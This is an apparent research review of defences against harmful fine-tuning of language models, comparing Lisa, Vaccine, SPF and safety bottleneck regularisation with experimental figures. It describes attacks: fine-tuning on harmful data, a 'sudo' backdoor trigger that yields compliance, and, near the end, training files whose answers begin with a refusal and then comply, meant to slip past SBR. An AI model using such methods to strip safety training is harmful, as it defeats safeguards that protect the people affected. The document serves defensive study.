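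The provider should stop the release if any setting that customers can choose produces a model that is clearly more harmful than the aligned model and still good at its task. With 699 test prompts, a rise in HS from 2 to 5 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If such models appear only at high learning rates or after many epochs, the provider can forbid those settings and test again at the new limits. A harmful model that has lost most of its ability is less dangerous, but the provider still shouldn't deliver it to a customer.

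HS should also have stopped rising by the last checkpoint. Carlini and colleagues recommended a similar check in 2019 for attacks on other machine-learning systems, which was to double the number of attack steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. If HS is still rising after 20 epochs, a customer who submits the finished model for another 20 will probably get a more harmful one. The provider should then hold back the release, even if HS is below its limit, until it has either blocked repeat jobs or tested the defence over their combined length.

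## Why a constrained model can still become harmful

Lisa and constrained SFT act throughout the customer's run, yet their protection weakens as the run gets longer. In May 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed that this happens because a large model has so many weights that many different combinations of them produce the same answers. In their account, training can therefore satisfy a defence's restrictions and still reach a combination that makes the model harmful.

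Suppose a model has only two weights, with the aligned version at (0, 0), and a defence keeps the customer's version within a distance of 1. Models at (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both 0.9 from the aligned version, but one might refuse harmful requests and the other comply. Training can move from one to the other along a circle without changing that distance.

Lu and colleagues call this redundancy, and support it with three tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

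### Holding the weights close

In one test, a model was trained on 500 harmful examples for 600 steps, with a penalty on the distance between its weights and those of the aligned model. Between steps 60 and 600, its harmful score (HS) rose from 8 to 73, while the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. A model trained on 500 film reviews without the penalty moved more than twice as far from the aligned model.

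A provider therefore can't judge safety from distance alone. A limit loose enough for the film-review model would also have let this attack through.

The test doesn't rule out that a tighter limit would work. The penalty allowed a distance of about 0.9, and the experiment doesn't show what would have happened at 0.1. The film-review model had no penalty to hold it back, so it may have moved further than it needed to. Lu and colleagues present the result as a case against defences such as Lisa, but it is weak evidence about Lisa itself, because Lisa's reference point moves with each phase and the refusal examples it trains on pull the model back towards safety.

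### Holding the representations close

Another test also trained the model on harmful data for 600 steps, but penalised changes in its internal vectors at every layer. Average drift stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, while HS rose from 12 to 59. Again, ordinary training on film reviews caused more drift than the attack did.

This weakens the case for using drift as a warning sign. Drift and harmfulness rose together when Huang and colleagues attacked undefended models, but a penalty can hold drift steady while harmfulness rises.

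An average over layers can also hide a large change in one of them. In a model with 32 layers, the average drift is 35 if every layer drifts by 35, and also if 31 layers drift by 20 and the last by 500. The test is therefore evidence against a general limit on drift, but not against controlling particular vectors on particular prompts. It also does not test Vaccine, which trains the model before the customer's run so that its refusals survive a disturbance, and puts no limit on drift during the run.

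### Training in random directions

The remaining test asked how rare harmful directions are. Lu and colleagues used LoRA at rank 1, so that the change to each weight matrix was

$$\Delta W = b\,a^\top$$

The vector $a$ was chosen at random and frozen, and only $b$ was trained. For an input $x$, the change in the layer's output is $b\,(a \cdot x)$, so it depends only on the part of $x$ that lies along $a$. If only a few directions in the weights led to harm, a random choice of $a$ should almost always miss them.

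HS exceeded 65 for all eight random choices. The eight weight changes were nearly perpendicular to one another, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.01.

Training can always start to lower the harmful loss. Let $G$ be the gradient of that loss with respect to the weight matrix. The gradient with respect to $b$ is then $Ga$, which is zero only if $a$ lies in the null space of $G$. A random $a$ has probability zero of lying there, so some change to $b$ lowers the loss.

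However, the slope may be very gentle, because in a layer with 4,096 inputs a random direction captures on average only 1/4,096 of the gradient's squared length. The proof therefore covers the first step, and only the experiment shows that continued training produces a harmful model.

A rank-1 update is also less restrictive than it sounds. If the test covered every linear layer, as the main experiments did, the trained vectors contained about 1.4 million numbers. That is a tiny share of the model's 8 billion weights, but it still lets training change the model in many ways.

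These eight trials show that a provider can't make a model safe just by blocking a few harmful directions. No defence was running, so they don't show that any particular defence fails. Perpendicular attacks also aren't necessarily independent. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites a finding by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that perpendicular refusal directions inside a model can still affect each other when researchers intervene on them. The eight weight changes might likewise all work by weakening the same internal signal.

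### Blocking attacks and protecting refusals

The finding that safety gradients are low-rank, meaning that a few directions make up most of the gradient, seems to contradict the random-direction test, in which almost any direction can break safety.

A model can be open to attack in many directions even if constraining a single direction would stop all of those attacks. Suppose a model has 100 weights and refuses harmful requests as long as their sum is above zero. In the aligned model, the sum is 10. An attacker can break the refusals by lowering any one weight by more than 10, which gives 100 perpendicular directions of attack. Freezing three weights still leaves 97 of them open. Keeping the sum constant blocks all 100, and because this constrains only one direction, the model can still change in 99 others.

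SPF, which removes conflicting parts of each update, works like the constraint on the sum. It searches for the directions that refusals depend on, which doesn't require predicting how the attacker will approach them. The random-direction test is therefore not evidence against SPF, which Lu and colleagues didn't include in their comparison.

In a real model, the directions that matter for safety can change as the weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* accepts that safety depends on a small set of directions, and cites earlier work in which removing a carefully chosen 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety. But because training can curve back towards those directions, a projection calculated once at the start may not be enough. SPF is less exposed to this problem because it recalculates its projection repeatedly, although each step still ignores curvature.

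### Do refusals have directions of their own?

SPF also works only if the protected directions matter little for the customer's task. In the 100-weight example, learning maths might require the sum to change, and the provider would then have to choose between improving the model's maths and preserving its refusals.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against separate safety directions. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and found the main directions of the difference. They then trained the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay in those directions.

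Compared with training within random directions, training within the main directions improved maths more when the data was maths and made the model more harmful when the data was harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions.

They also tried to remove the harm caused by training on a contaminated file, with 20% harmful examples and 80% maths. On Qwen2.5-3B, training on this file raised the maths score from 0.61 to 0.73 and harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. When the projection kept half of the directions, the maths score was 0.65 and harmfulness was 1.69, so it removed 58% of the added harm and 67% of the gain in maths. Choosing the directions at random did no worse.

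Harmful training and safety training did not use the same part of the weights, which one would expect them to do if safety had a region of its own. In the aligned models, the greatest overlap was between maths training and harmful training. The internal vectors showed a similar lack of separation, with two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapping less with each other than with maths prompts.

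By contrast, Zhang and colleagues measured low-rank gradients, and Yang and colleagues found a narrow basin of safe weights along AsFT's alignment direction.

Ponkshe and colleagues analysed complete weight changes, which include much that is unrelated to refusal, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked only at the gradient of the loss on refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues reached the same conclusion with models trained only on safe answers, but those answers presumably include helpful ones as well as refusals. Measuring overlap also misses some differences, because two kinds of training can use the same ten directions and still move the model differently within them.

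The 2025 results raise the most doubt about Safe LoRA and AsFT, which take their direction from the same subtraction. AsFT may still work, because its penalty is close to a plain penalty on distance. The results are less relevant to SPF, which takes its directions from a refusal alone, but they leave open whether the customer's task uses those directions too. Low-rank gradients show that there are few such directions, but not that only refusals use them. The best evidence that sharing them does little harm in practice is that SPF hardly changed maths scores, a result reported by its developers.

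### Safety bottleneck regularisation

Lu and colleagues draw a different conclusion from redundancy. They conclude that if training can get round any constraint inside the model, the provider should put the constraint at the end, because every route through the model passes there.

A language model chooses its next token from a single vector, the final hidden state $h$. It gives each token $t$ the score

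$$\text{score}(t) = h^\top w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a vector for that token. Suppose a refusal token has the vector (1, 0) and a compliant token has (0, 1). If $h$ is (2, 0), the scores are 2 and 0, and the model picks the refusal with a probability of 0.88. However much the earlier layers change, that probability stays the same as long as $h$ and the token vectors do. LoRA normally leaves the token vectors frozen, but a service that trains all the weights would have to freeze them separately.

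Safety bottleneck regularisation (SBR) holds $h$ in place on a few harmful questions, called anchors. Before the customer's run, the provider feeds each anchor $x_k$ to the aligned model and stores the final hidden state at the last position of the prompt. During the run, the program minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\text{aligned}}(x_k)\big\|^2$$

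The main experiments used a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 50 and $K = 8$ anchors, drawn at random from a pool of 24 questions such as how to make a bomb or launder money. If the state for one anchor moves by 0.2 and the other seven don't move, the average squared distance is 0.005 and the penalty adds 0.25 to the loss. The provider needs no harmful answers and doesn't have to read the customer's file. Using eight anchors slowed training by 7%.

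The comparison used files with 10% harmful examples. The table gives HS for each kind of customer data, then the averages for HS and fine-tuning accuracy (FA).

| Method | SST-2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average HS | Average FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 67.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.2 | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| Vaccine | 61.4 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 62.9 | 62.53 | 73.34 |
| Booster | 59.8 | 63.7 | 71.5 | 54.3 | 62.33 | 73.66 |
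| Lisa | 52.5 | 58.7 | 40.4 | 58.2 | 52.45 | 73.50 |
| Constrained SFT | 25.9 | 30.1 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 25.10 | 76.04 |
| SBR | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.68 | 78.17 |

SBR was by far the safest and did not reduce accuracy on average. It also worked on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions on which Booster and Antibody did badly in other experiments. In a longer run of 50 epochs, SBR's HS stayed low, while the HS of the other defences passed 30 within the first 10 epochs.

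Some of the gap may come from tuning. Lu and colleagues used the published settings for Lisa, Vaccine and Booster, and TamperBench showed that Booster can improve a great deal when tuned for the specific model. SBR wasn't sensitive to its settings. On film reviews, any $\lambda$ from 10 to 100 gave good results, and raising it to 200 lowered accuracy by a little over a point.

The choice of layer mattered far more. With the same kind of penalty on layer 2 of 32, HS was 76.8, and on layer 30 it was still 55.9. It dropped to 5.8 only when the penalty was on the last layer. Two unconstrained layers were apparently enough for training to rebuild the harmful answers, which is probably the paper's most direct evidence for redundancy. However, internal vectors tend to be smaller in early layers, so the same $\lambda$ may have constrained those layers less.

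### Do a few anchors cover other kinds of harm?

The redundancy argument also applies to SBR. Eight anchors with 4,096 numbers each fix 32,768 numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains about 42 million weights in this model. A fine-tuned model could therefore match the aligned one perfectly on all eight questions and still answer every other harmful question.

Training didn't produce such a model in these experiments. Even a single random anchor reduced HS from 67.8 to about 6 on film reviews. To explain this, Lu and colleagues measured how far other prompts lie from the anchor about making a bomb. The average squared distance was about 2.5 for 100 other harmful questions and 6.8 for 100 film reviews. If harmful questions form a tight cluster, a weight change that moves the others will usually move the anchor too, and the penalty will limit that change.

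This evidence is weaker than it looks because the harmful prompts are mostly short questions and the film reviews are not. The harmful prompts may therefore cluster together partly because they are questions. Harmless questions on sensitive subjects would have been a better comparison. The anchors also closely resemble the attack data. For example, one anchor is about how to make a homemade bomb, and one of the attacker's questions is about the cheapest and easiest way to make one.

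Work on how models refuse gives some independent support. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the internal direction linked to refusing was similar across different kinds of harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found more variety, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions for eleven kinds of refusal. But some of these refusals had nothing to do with danger, such as declining a task the model can't do, and the safety-related ones were more alike. Pushing the model along any of the eleven directions made it refuse about equally often.

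Anchors about dangerous requests may therefore preserve refusals of other dangerous requests fairly well, but other kinds of refusal less well. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction from a model, its safety refusals fell sharply, but it still declined about 30% to 50% of unanswerable or incomplete requests. A customer's model could keep refusing to explain bomb-making but start claiming abilities it doesn't have.

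The pattern may not hold for every model either. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusals depended on a specific sense of harm in two and on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear. SBR did well on three model families, but all the models had 7 or 8 billion weights.

A backdoor test offers better evidence than the distances do. Lu and colleagues put 100 harmful questions into a file of 1,000 examples. Fifty were paired with refusals, and the other 50 ended with the word "sudo" and were paired with harmful answers. None of the anchors contains that word, so a model could incur no penalty and still comply whenever "sudo" appeared. HS on questions with the word was 65.7 without a defence, 16.9 with constrained SFT and 4.7 with SBR. Protection evidently extended beyond the anchors, at least against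 50 backdoor examples.

### Does the last prompt position govern the whole answer?

Holding $h$ constant at the end of the prompt fixes the probabilities for the first token of the answer, so SBR's guarantee covers only that token. Every later token comes from a later hidden state, which SBR doesn't constrain.

Fixing the first token may often be enough, because safety training mostly affects how an answer begins, and a model that starts to refuse usually continues. The last prompt position also seems to be the right place to intervene. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal vector at the end of the user's question mainly reflects whether the question is harmful, while the vector at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. When they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples, the models began to comply but still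 represented the questions as harmful, which suggests that the fine-tuning damaged the decision to refuse, the part that SBR protects.

That decision depends on the formatting. Without the closing formatting tokens, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 58.9% of harmful questions, down from 96.0% with them. A hosted service usually adds these tokens itself, and should format its anchors exactly like its customers' prompts.

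The later tokens are a more serious gap. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a reason why safety training hardly affects them. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the rest of the refusal is already likely, so training on those tokens changes the model little. The paper describes an attack that inserts harmful text at a random point in the answer, which the model then tends to continue. Refusals also don't always start at the first token. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that they typically begin within the first 20.

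A customer could exploit this with training data alone. Each harmful example would open with the model's usual refusal and then answer the question. The aligned model already prefers the first token of that refusal, so these examples would put little pressure on the anchored state to move, and the penalty would have little effect.

### Attacks that SBR has not faced

Lu and colleagues report no attack of this kind, or any other designed to defeat SBR, and nobody seems to have tested SBR independently yet. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the SBR paper, so it has been peer reviewed, but reviewers don't normally repeat the experiments. Zloczower and colleagues broke six defences with longer training, but SBR was not among them. By comparison, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* tested its own method, Patcher, against four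 kinds of adaptive attack, including changes to the training settings and the loss function.

A hosted customer can't rewrite the loss function, so the attacks that matter most for SBR use the training data. Besides using answers that open with a refusal, a customer could repeat the backdoor attack with thousands of examples instead of 50, or upload a file that is mostly harmful. On Gemma-1.1-7B, HS rose from 4.2 at a harmful ratio of 5% to 10.3 at 30%, the highest ratio in the published tests.

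A provider could draw new anchors for every job, so that nobody can design a training file to evade them. It could also anchor hidden states partway through an answer, such as after the first 5 or 20 tokens of a refusal, to constrain positions that SBR leaves free. These additional anchors would take more computation and might restrict the customer's task more than eight anchors at the end of a prompt do.
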